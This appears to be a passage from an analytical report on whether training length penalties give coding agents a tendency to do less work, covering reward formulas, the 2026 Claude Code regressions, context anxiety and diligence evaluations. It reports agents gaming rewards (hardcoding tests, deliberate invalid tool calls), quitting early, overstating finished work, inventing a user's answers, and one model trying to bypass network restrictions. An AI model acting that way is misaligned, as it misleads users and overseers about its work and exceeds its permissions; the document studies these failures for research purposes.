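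Opening a file adds a tool call and the file's contents to *x*, so an agent that leaves files unread incurs a smaller penalty, which is the incentive premise 1 describes. Other parts of the reward counter this incentive, because the agent also earns reward for correct code and loses some if it creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished. The formula shows that the pressure exists, but not that it made the agent less thorough.

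The effect of a length penalty depends on how it is applied, as two experimental systems show. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose training penalises length only when the agent has solved the task. A failed run earns zero whether it took one step or a hundred, so the agent gains nothing by failing sooner. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes a penalty on any turn longer than 2,048 tokens, except the last. An agent can avoid this penalty by spreading its work over more turns, so the penalty rewards short messages but not early stopping.

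There is less evidence that a penalty changes when agents stop. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains an agent to judge code, reports a run with a length penalty that was always on. The agent's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and its median output from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, while a measure of task success dropped from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's own design applies the penalty only to high-scoring attempts that are long for their group, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. This shortened the outputs and avoided the late decline in reward seen in the run without length control.

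*ASTRA* (2026) describes a stronger effect in agents that call tools over many turns. Its normal reward combines how much of the task the agent completed with how efficiently it used its tools. When the researchers rewarded only efficiency, the number of turns fell sharply and training later collapsed. When they rewarded only completion, the agent called more and more tools until training also collapsed. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that a strong penalty on tool use early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

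Some developers penalize early stopping. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training for coding agents that subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the agent quits before making a minimum number of tool calls. This penalty is only needed if agents can sometimes gain by quitting early, so early exits were probably a problem or at least a concern. Its effect is limited because an agent can still quit once it has made the minimum number of calls.

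Training can also reward avoiding work when response length doesn't affect the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version of Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, and trains the next version on them, as often as every five hours. At first, the training process discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this spared it a negative reward. Later, it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply, and the team had to change the reward.

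In both cases, training penalized failed attempts but not missing ones. That is enough to make giving up worthwhile on hard tasks, even if there is no penalty for using tokens. These cases are good evidence for the part of premise 1 about early stopping, but they don't support the usual explanation that developers were trying to save computing time.

### Running out of room

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once, and a long agent run can fill it. Developers also set limits on tokens, turns and time during training, and they have to decide what reward to give a run that hits one of them.

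Developers differ in how they handle runs that hit a limit. In the *Laguna* report, a run scores zero if it times out or reaches the maximum number of steps. In *FrogNano*, a run that has solved the task but hit a limit gets half marks. *DAPO* points out that penalising every answer that gets cut off can punish sound reasoning just for being long. When its researchers ignored such answers in training instead, the score on the competition problems rose from 30 to 36. Cursor trains Composer to summarise its own progress so that it can continue past the limit.

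A token limit can reward brevity even without a length penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) analyses training where a model must solve several problems within one shared token budget and earns credit for each correct answer. Suppose a concise run finishes all four problems in a batch, while a wordy run finishes only three. If the two runs are equally accurate on the first three, and the fourth answer has an 80% chance of being right, the concise run earns 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 more on average. Unlike with a per-token penalty, extra reasoning reduces the reward only when it leaves too few tokens for another answer.

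The effect on an agent depends on whether it can tell how close it is to the limit. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of passing if it stops now and a 65% chance if it continues and finishes within the limit. If there is a 30% risk that continuing will hit the limit and get no reward, its chance of success if it continues is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, so stopping is better. If the agent knew that the limit was far away, it should continue. An agent that never knows will learn to stop early even when it has no need to.

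Anthropic describes a remedy for this in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. As agents in training became more capable, they ran into the context limit more often, so Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of its context window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was close and to keep working when it was not. Anthropic found that this training, along with other measures, was effective at limiting what it calls agentic "laziness", where a model stops too soon, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners.

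This is the closest a leading developer has come to confirming that training conditions affect early stopping. It fits Greenblatt's conjecture that agents stop early because long runs risked failure during training. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it combined the change with other measures, so the effect of the context information alone is unknown. The evidence also supports uncertainty about how much context remained as a cause, which is different from a reward for short work. If that uncertainty was the main cause, some of the apparent laziness was caution, and better information would reduce it without changing the reward.

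### When a length penalty favours cheating

An invented example shows when a length penalty would lead to omission and when it would lead to cheating. Suppose that an agent's average reward for a course of action is

`reward = chance of passing − λ × thousands of tokens`

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. The agent has three options. An honest solution passes 60% of the time and takes 40,000 tokens. Hardcoding passes 95% of the time and takes 8,000 tokens. A stub, meaning a function with nothing but a placeholder inside, passes 2% of the time and takes 1,000 tokens.

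| λ | Honest solution | Hardcoding | Stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.015 |
| 0.015 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | −0.60 | 0.71 | −0.01 |

Hardcoding scores highest in every row, including the first, which has no token penalty. It passes most often, so the penalty is not needed to explain its lead there. The penalty does change the order of the other two options. The honest solution's chance of passing is 0.58 higher than the stub's, but it uses 39,000 more tokens, so the stub scores higher once λ exceeds 0.58 / 39, or about 0.015 per thousand tokens.

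Now suppose the developer adds held-out tests, which cut the chance that hardcoding passes to 2%. Hardcoding now passes no more often than the stub and takes more work, so it earns less reward than the stub at any positive λ. The honest solution earns the most reward when λ is below about 0.015. Above that, the stub does, so even with good tests, too high a penalty trains the agent to quit, though not to cheat.

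The penalty matters most for cheating when the honest solution and hardcoding are about equally likely to pass. If both pass 60% of the time, they earn the same reward at λ = 0, and any penalty favours hardcoding because it uses 32,000 fewer tokens. A penalty can even outweigh a better chance of passing. If hardcoding passes 50% of the time and honest work 60%, hardcoding earns the most reward once λ exceeds 0.10 / 32, or about 0.003, until the stub overtakes it at about 0.07. The low-effort explanation of cheating needs cases like this one, where the penalty leads an agent to cheat when it would otherwise do honest work.

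Penalising length only in successful runs, as *FrogNano* does, reduces quitting but not cheating. In the example, the average reward would become the chance of passing × (1 − λ × thousands of tokens). With the original numbers, the stub would earn more than honest work only when λ exceeds about 0.024, at which point the penalty cancels nearly all the reward for an honest success. Hardcoding still benefits from being short, because a run that passes the tests by cheating counts as a success.

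The effect of λ depends on the length of the task. *Selective Latent Thinking* used a penalty of 0.005 per token, or 5 per thousand tokens, on answers that averaged under 100 tokens. At that rate, the honest coding run would lose 200 points for a chance to gain 1. Penalizing each additional token less than the one before, as Cursor does, is one way to keep long tasks worth finishing.

The example leaves out how the agent finds its options. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, so a model that never attempts hardcoding during training will not learn it, however high the reward would be. The example shows which behaviour the reward favours, but a trained agent may not have learned that behaviour.

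### What developers have not published

Nobody outside the leading companies can put numbers into that calculation for Claude Code or Codex. Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 with techniques including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but it gives no reward formula. *DAPO* said in 2025 that key details of how OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, were hidden. Even Cursor, which published the form of its penalty, did not give the values of *k* and *q* or the weights on tokens, tool calls and turns.

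The most useful missing fact is whether a length penalty applies to failed runs, because that largely determines whether an agent gains by giving up. It would also help to know how much reward a run gets when it reaches the context limit, and how often the training tests accept hardcoded answers. Premise 1 is well supported for Kimi k1.5 and Composer 2, whose developers published the incentive and their reasons for it. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, it is a reasonable guess based on what similar developers do and on the cost of tokens.

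## Token costs, effort settings and length limits in use

Developers can also reduce computing time after training by changing how a product runs the model. They can request less reasoning, delete old text from the conversation or instruct the model to be brief. These changes do not alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so if the model becomes less thorough as a result, that is not the learned tendency that the low-effort explanation requires.

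The best-documented case is Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Users complained for weeks about skipped steps and early stops, and two of them published counts from thousands of sessions. Anthropic eventually named three product changes that had made the agent worse. The dates of the counts do not match the dates of the changes, though press accounts have treated them as one story.

### Effort levels and adaptive thinking

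An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, longer thinking generally improves output but takes more time and uses more of a customer's allowance. Anthropic offers several effort levels that balance output quality against time and usage differently. Claude Code sends the chosen level to the model with each request, and users can change it by typing `/effort`. When Anthropic lowered the default level, most users kept the new default, even after the company added notices about it.

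Adaptive thinking is a separate control. Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, described it in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaints. In adaptive mode the model determines how long it thinks, whereas earlier models had a fixed thinking budget. Anthropic made this mode the default when it launched Claude Opus 4.6, which Cherny dates to 9 February. The amount of reasoning depends partly on the model's estimate of how hard the task is, which it presumably learned to make in training.

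### Laurenzo's audit

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She attached an audit based on the logs of her collaborator Ben Vanik, who also posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and wrote the report, which covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April, mostly on low-level software such as graphics drivers.

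| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Self-reversals ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Uses of "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | not given | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

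The main finding is in the first two rows. At the start, the agent typically read a file, along with related files and tests, before changing it. By mid-March, a third of its edits were to files it had not recently opened. Some of these edits put new code between a function and the comment that described it.

Vanik also wrote a script that checked the agent's message whenever it tried to stop. If the message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?", the script told the agent to carry on. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March. In 73 of those cases the agent blamed a failure on code written earlier, in 40 it asked for permission to continue, and in 18 it proposed stopping.

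The report concludes that when thinking is shallow, the model "defaults to the cheapest action available". It attributes this to a shortage of reasoning, which it blames on Anthropic, so its account only resembles the low-effort explanation. The bad behaviour it lists includes no hardcoded tests or disabled checks, so the audit is about omissions and careless work.

Some of the report's numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the report, the script never fired before 8 March, but Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the zero may only mean that he had not written the script yet. Phrases such as "existing bug" would also trigger the script when the agent had found an old bug and fixed it. The report gives a total of 173 cases, but its categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176. The sample from the good period is also small. The 72 edits made without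 a recent read were 6.2% of all edits in that period, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 from 8 to 23 March.

Vanik's workload had also grown, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although he typed about the same number of prompts. The report estimates that the extra sessions account for a five- to tenfold increase, and that agents making mistakes and retrying account for most of the rest. One Hacker News commenter suggested another confounding factor, that dozens of agents writing code at once had left a code base that no agent could maintain.

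These problems don't explain the whole decline. The agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, before the expansion. The later increase in interruptions also shows that Vanik found more to correct, even if harder projects account for some of the increase.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The first change described in Anthropic's explanation of 23 April was to Claude Code's default effort level. Opus 4.6 had started out there on high effort, and it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer, so cost was a secondary motive. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) had described the change as a way to save tokens. Anthropic restored high effort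 on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the agent can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but they drop conversations left idle for too long. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, to make resuming them faster and cheaper. The program was supposed to do this once per session, but it did so on every turn from then on.

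The agent therefore kept working with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made requests miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Some heavy users may have run into it constantly. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions on his computer and guessed that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones.

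The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, which made it better at hard problems but used more output tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

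The word limit restricted only the agent's text, but it could also have led to less work, because an agent may use the text between tool calls to plan and to check what it has found. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* argued similarly that an agent told not to narrate its deliberation skips the narration that would expose a mistake. But a 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and Anthropic does not say whether the agent lost those points by leaving work unfinished or by getting it wrong.

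Some users doubted Anthropic's stated motives. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and used latency as an excuse. Anthropic did have reasons to save computing. It told Fortune that compute was a constraint across the whole industry, and a report cited in a later Fortune (2026) article said it was moving business customers to usage-based pricing. The difference between the two motives matters little for the low-effort explanation, because neither involved retraining the model.

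### Comparing the dates

The timeline contradicts two accounts of Laurenzo's audit. Nolan wrote in July that Anthropic had attributed the "laziness" in the audit partly to an attempt to make the model more concise, and InfoQ wrote that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic gave.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Overlap with the audit's logs |
|---|---|---|
| From about 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking | Most of the period |
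| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered to medium | The last four weeks |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug deletes earlier reasoning | The last seven days |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits in the system prompt | None |

The word limit cannot explain anything Laurenzo reported, because the logs end on 1 April and she filed her complaint the next day, two weeks before the limit existed.

The bug could have affected only the final week. Users' interruptions nearly doubled around then, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, and the bug may have contributed. But reads per edit were already 1.7 in the week of 16 March and stayed between 1.6 and 2.0 afterwards. The last of the script's 173 interventions came on 25 March, the day before the bug appeared.

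The lower effort default is a better candidate, since it came four days before the script began to fire. But most of the drop in reading had already happened. Reads per edit fell week by week from the end of January, from 21.8 to 6.3, 5.2 and then 2.8, all before 4 March. The first figure covers only three days of logs, so the fall from 21.8 may be noise, but the ratio also roughly halved between the next two weeks and the week of 16 February.

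The length of the agent's reasoning followed a similar pattern. After early March, Claude Code no longer stored the reasoning where users could read it, so benvanik estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. In blocks where both were available, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. The typical block had about 2,200 characters until 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March. Length did not visibly drop after the default setting changed, as one would expect if benvanik had chosen his own setting. He wrote on Hacker News that the trouble persisted with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. In a comment quoted in vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo similarly said that no combination of effort settings they had tried changed what she called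 the "easiest-path bias".

Anthropic's three changes may well explain many other people's complaints in March and April. They explain little of the decline in this audit.

### What changed in February

The launch of Opus 4.6 fits the dates better. The logs begin on 30 January, before that model was available, so the earliest sessions presumably used an older one. If so, the audit compares two models with different weights, and part of the difference could come from what Opus 4.6 learned in training. Willison's remark that "the models themselves were not to blame" is a fair summary of the postmortem, but it covers only changes made from March onwards.

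Adaptive thinking arrived with the same launch, and there is some direct evidence against it. According to vibecodehq, Cherny acknowledged on Hacker News that it was giving too little reasoning to certain turns. In the examples he examined, the model did no reasoning on the turns where it made things up and reasoned at length on the turns it got right. Another user there reported that raising the effort level and turning adaptive thinking off restored roughly the performance he had seen before March, though his tokens ran out 40% faster. Vanik had the opposite experience with the same settings, and neither man ran a controlled test.

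If adaptive thinking was the cause, both Anthropic and the model contributed, because Anthropic switched the feature on and the model misjudged how much thinking the task needed. An agent that wrongly judges a task to be easy will skip necessary steps even if it has no preference for doing less work.

Vanik suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because signature length varied more by time of day after 8 March. Before that date, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour as in the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times as long. But the later figure depends on the hour from 1 a.m., which has only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and the one from 6 a.m., which has 50, the ratio is 2,616 / 988, or 2.6 again. So the logs are not good evidence of rationing by load. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models,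 and Cherny said that hiding the reasoning from users had no effect on the reasoning itself.

### When an agent believes it is running out of room

An agent can also stop early because it misjudges how much of its budget is left. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, encountered this when it adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model tracked its own context window and hurried to finish as it neared the limit. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it had little room left, even if it had plenty. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition's engineers called this "context anxiety".

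Instructions at the start of the conversation were not enough to stop it, so they added reminders at the end too. Switching on a version with a million-token window and then capping use at 200,000 tokens worked well. The model then estimated that it had plenty of room, and it behaved normally.

Cognition gives no figures for the trick's effect, but it is close to an experiment because the model still had to work within 200,000 tokens and the main change was how much room it appeared to have. A general tendency to do less work should have persisted after that change. Anthropic's experience with Haiku 4.5 also suggests that the model's view of its remaining room matters, because accurate information about the context window helped reduce early stopping.

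Sonnet 4.5 did not save effort in other ways. It wrote notes for itself without being told to, wrote more of them when its context window was shorter, and sometimes used more tokens on these notes than on solving the problem. It probably learned to tidy up near a limit, and Cognition suspects that training had taught it to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would use. This habit led to unfinished work because the model misjudged how close it was to the limit.

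Users reported similar behaviour in 2026. One person who used Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot wrote on Hacker News that it had started producing phrases such as "I've been burning too many tokens". Another said that Claude Code kept suggesting it was late and time to stop, and thought he might have told it about his deadline. In Vanik's logs, however, only four of the script's interventions concerned session length. A bigger context window is not a general cure either. Two other commenters thought the million-token window had made Opus 4.6 worse, and one of them had recovered roughly the old performance by turning it off.

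### Settings and trained habits

The change of 4 March shows how pressure for speed and lower costs can produce worse work from an unchanged model. Anthropic lowered a default setting after its own tests had shown a small loss, and users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. A product can also use a different model for part of a job. InfoQ reports that Reddit users said Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. Counts of shortcuts in a product are therefore poor evidence of a learned tendency unless one knows the settings and which model did the work.

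An effort setting acts through what the model has learned. Anthropic doesn't explain how its models come to respond to effort levels, though the target-length training in *L1* shows one way to teach such a response. Suppose that a model on medium effort writes shorter reasoning and also opens fewer files. The user or the product asked for the shorter reasoning, but opening fewer files would be a habit the model brought from training. Premise 2 of the low-effort argument depends on this kind of carry-over. The Claude Code episode can't establish that it happens, because nobody ran the same tasks at different effort levels and published how many files the agent read.

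Users of other products made similar complaints. The Copilot user also noticed that the phrase "simplest fix" tended to come just before useless code. Jaeger wrote in *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, on Cursor's user forum, that the agents usually did only about 20% of what he had explained in detail. Someone replied that he should raise the reasoning level from high, the default there, to maximum. Cursor and Copilot don't use Claude Code's defaults or system prompt, and Anthropic says that its three changes did not affect developers who access the models directly. If these users were right that the agent had become worse, the cause was in the model or in the other products. But the public argument over Claude Code may have primed them to see a decline, and a few anecdotes can't show which explanation is correct.

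The postmortem adds some evidence for premise 1. Anthropic lists model training, along with the prompt and product changes, among the methods it used to reduce verbosity as it prepared for Opus 4.7. So at least one leading developer of coding agents has said that it trains for brevity, which was previously a guess based on smaller companies' papers. Anthropic says the target was wordy output, but not whether the training also rewarded fewer tool calls or finishing earlier. The model was still wordy enough at release that Anthropic thought it needed the word limit.

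## Do models have a general tendency to do less work?

Premise 2 of the low-effort argument is that pressure for brevity gives models a general tendency to do less work. Examples of unfinished work can't establish this by themselves, because an agent can leave work unfinished for reasons other than saving effort.

### What would show a general tendency

Suppose again that an agent updates four of the twelve files and reports that the job is done. Its search may have missed the other eight. It may have interpreted the request as covering only one folder, or misjudged its context window as almost full. Or it may have identified the other eight files, had enough context and the tools to edit them, and stopped anyway. Only this last case is low effort. All of these cases look the same in the result, but they should need different fixes.

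| Why the agent stopped at four files | What should fix it |
|---|---|
| Inability | Better tools or a more capable model |
| Misunderstanding | A clearer request |
| False belief about its budget | Accurate information about the room left |
| Low effort | A demand for thoroughness, or higher stakes |

A fix is good evidence for a cause only if it changes one thing. Asking the agent to "update all twelve files, including the eight in the second folder" pushes it to be thorough, but also clears up any misunderstanding about which files to edit. Telling the agent that a hospital will use the code to time medication raises the stakes without clarifying which files to edit.

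Low effort on one task does not establish a general tendency. Premise 2 requires that a model leave some of the requested work undone on many unrelated tasks, such as writing lists, reading files and running tests, even though it could do that work with the tools and budget it has. It also requires that whatever increases the share left undone on one kind of task, such as a length penalty in training, increases it on the others. The model's errors should also lean towards too little work. A model that does too little on half its tasks and too much on the other half is bad at judging how much work people want, which is different from preferring to do less.

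Two of the cases already described do poorly by these standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped hurrying once its context window looked bigger, which suggests it had been misjudging its budget. GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell when Aider's developer used emotional appeals to make the task seem more important.

### Short answers to long requests

The most direct attempt to measure this tendency is an experiment in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, from December 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek three kinds of request: a multi-part explanation of the foundations of quantum mechanics, a list of at least eight problems in aligning AI with human values, and a 1,000-word essay.

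The researchers ran each request in two modes. The ordinary mode used a temperature of zero, where temperature controls how random the choice of words is. The detailed mode used a temperature of about 0.7 and added an instruction to be as exhaustive and lengthy as possible. The researchers also scored how many of the expected topics the ordinary answer covered.

| Model and request | Words, ordinary | Words, detailed | Topics covered, ordinary |
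|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 70% |
| GPT-4o, list of problems | 299 | 269 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | 30% |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 20% |

The essays are the best evidence of a general tendency to do less work. GPT-4o wrote about a third of the length the user had asked for, then almost the full length when told to be exhaustive. The request was clear the first time, and the second answer shows that the model could write that much. Low effort is therefore a reasonable explanation, and a better one than inability or misunderstanding.

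The list is harder to interpret. GPT-4o gave five problems when the user wanted at least eight, and telling it to be exhaustive made its second answer 30 words shorter. The paper takes this as a bias towards brevity strong enough to override instructions. But if both a longer and a shorter second answer count as evidence that the model was holding back, the comparison can't count against the hypothesis. The topic score is also a poor measure of omission, since an answer missing three items scored 90%.

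A larger problem is that the researchers changed the instruction and the temperature together. The extra instruction probably caused most of the difference in the essays, but the experiment can't confirm that. It also has only one word count for each condition, so we can't tell how much the answers would vary if the same request were repeated. All the requests were for prose and involved no files, tools or tests, so the results are weak evidence about whether coding agents have the same habit.

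Missing items can also come from scattered oversights. The paper points out that a model that follows each instruction 90% of the time would follow all ten in a set only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, if the chances are independent. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time. On the same assumption, a success rate of 83% per instruction would produce that result. Having the model check and correct its answer doubled the success rate in that work. Such oversights could explain a forgotten topic, but not an essay that stops at a third of the requested length.

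The paper suggests that preference training taught the models that shorter is better, possibly because developers had overcorrected for wordiness. It doesn't test this, which would require comparing one model before and after that stage of training, and it gives no evidence of an overcorrection for either model.

Another experiment in the same paper found no sign that models put in less effort as a conversation goes on. The researchers gave each model 12 facts to remember, then sent it 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text at every turn and asked for short summaries or answers that depended on the facts. GPT-4o still remembered all 12 facts when the researchers stopped its run at turn 142, and DeepSeek's model remembered them for the full 200 turns. But repeating 12 facts takes little effort, so a model could not have saved much by doing less.

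### Anthropic's diligence tests

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports four tests that are closer to a coding agent's work. Anthropic ran them because the cause of a common failure, leaving out important information, seems to have changed. Early Claude models didn't notice the information, while recent ones increasingly notice it but still don't mention it, perhaps because they are focused narrowly on the task or because changing course would be inconvenient.

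The test of "lazy investigation" uses small, deliberately misleading code bases. For example, one function silently caps a number that another function passes to it. The model has to say what value the program ends up using, which it can get right only by following the code through several files. Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did.

This score measures cutting corners only indirectly, because it depends on whether the answer is right, and a model can open every file and still misread the code. Opus 4.8 is the stronger programmer, so part of its gain over Opus 4.7 could be ability. Rerunning Opus 4.7 with a warning that the function names can't be trusted would help separate the causes. If it then got everything right, it had the ability all along, but it could still have skipped the files either to save effort or because it saw no reason to doubt the names.

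In the flawed-results test, the model has to report a figure from data with a few bad entries. The code it works with may mishandle these, for instance by counting a broken measurement as zero, which distorts an average. Models that fail usually notice the problem and report the figure anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often, and Opus 4.8 is the first model with a perfect score. Such a failure is better evidence of a disposition than a wrong answer about a function, because the model has already done the difficult part by noticing the problem. But the model could also be taking the user's request for a number too literally.

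The third test measures honesty about unfinished work. Anthropic gives the model the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, with failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved, and asks it to summarise what it did. The request doesn't mention problems and sometimes praises the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview did so in 27.6%. The card describes this as a five-fold drop, but 27.6% is more than seven times 3.7%.

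These summaries are weak evidence about effort, because reporting that a test fails takes one more sentence, and the model writes it after the work is done. The stronger model was less candid, so limited ability can't fully explain the lack of candor.

In the last test, the user asks for the exact command to run a program that the model never saw in training. In one variant, the model cannot look up the command and should say so. In the other, the user passes on a slightly wrong example from a colleague, and the model should check it with the tools provided. Opus 4.8 came close to a perfect score on both, a more than ten-fold improvement over Opus 4.7. Only the variant with tools is relevant to effort, because without tools the model has no work to skip.

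Anthropic warns that all four are relatively simple "toy" tests and much shorter than the sessions in which Claude is most likely to fail this way. In the summary test, the model also describes work that it didn't do itself. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 sometimes reasons about how its outputs will be graded. It may therefore behave better on a short test than in ordinary use.

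The same card, however, gives five examples from longer work in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a human researcher, and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads the examples as mostly Claude lying, being lazy and taking shortcuts, or dropping the ball. Laziness is a less obvious explanation for the two skipped checks, because an agent that weighed effort against results would run a check that takes almost no effort and could save the whole project. Skipping it suggests that the agent didn't doubt its result or has no settled habit of checking. Both examples are also labeled "ignored correction", which fits an overconfident agent.

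### What later models show

Anthropic has continued to publish related measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's reading of the system card for those models, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5's rate was about the same as Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 sessions that one model staged and another scored. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the scores for false claims of completion and for failure to disclose "bad or lazy behavior" from earlier in the session. In its October model report, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved again on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including false claims to have finished a task. When asked to summarise sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated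 grader, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned those changes 96.2% of the time.

Most of these scores measure whether a model reports its unfinished work, not how much work it leaves unfinished. A model could skip as many files as its predecessor and score far better by reporting that it skipped them. Users benefit from such reports, but the better score is almost no evidence for or against premise 2.

The test of lazy investigation is more relevant to whether models tend to do less work. Anthropic ran it again for Claude Opus 5 in July, along with the tests of flawed results and overconfidence. The summary of the Opus 5 system card reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. So the care that Opus 4.8 showed in May did not fully carry over to Opus 5.

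### Evidence from real sessions

Staged tests can't show how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. Researchers had a language model review 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and their own work, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better checked than the session record supports. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

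That 1.8% doesn't measure how often agents make too little effort. The researchers decided not to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. Some overselling also takes a good deal of work. In one severe case, an agent did far more work than it would have taken to write one sentence saying that its tool for asking the user questions was broken. The tool returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent invented an answer after each one. It wrote these supposed decisions into a planning file and presented them as the user's own.

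Stuart Russell's story of the agent that opened 11 of 80 files and reported all 80 done fits the low-effort explanation better, because coding agents can open files and the request was clear. But it is an anecdote about one session, and without the log there is no way to tell whether the agent believed it was running out of room or lost track of which files it had read. The Claude Code logs from early 2026 do show a sustained fall in how much the agent read, but the model and its settings changed during the same period.

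### Agents that do too much

If models had a strong general tendency to do less, unrequested work should be rare. Anthropic reviewed several tens of thousands of transcripts from the training of Sonnet 5 and found some cases, as with earlier models, in which the model completed tasks and added features that nobody had requested. Outside users who tried it before release complained of "overeager workarounds" when they had deliberately withheld a tool. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get around network restrictions to finish the user's task. Together with similar incidents, these attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 responses.

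SWE-chat similarly found that many of the severe cases in which agents weakened or avoided a review of their work came from too much initiative. Several agents had instructions to coordinate other agents and leave the programming to them, but wrote the code themselves. They took on extra programming and skipped the review, which fits eagerness to finish better than a single preference for less work.

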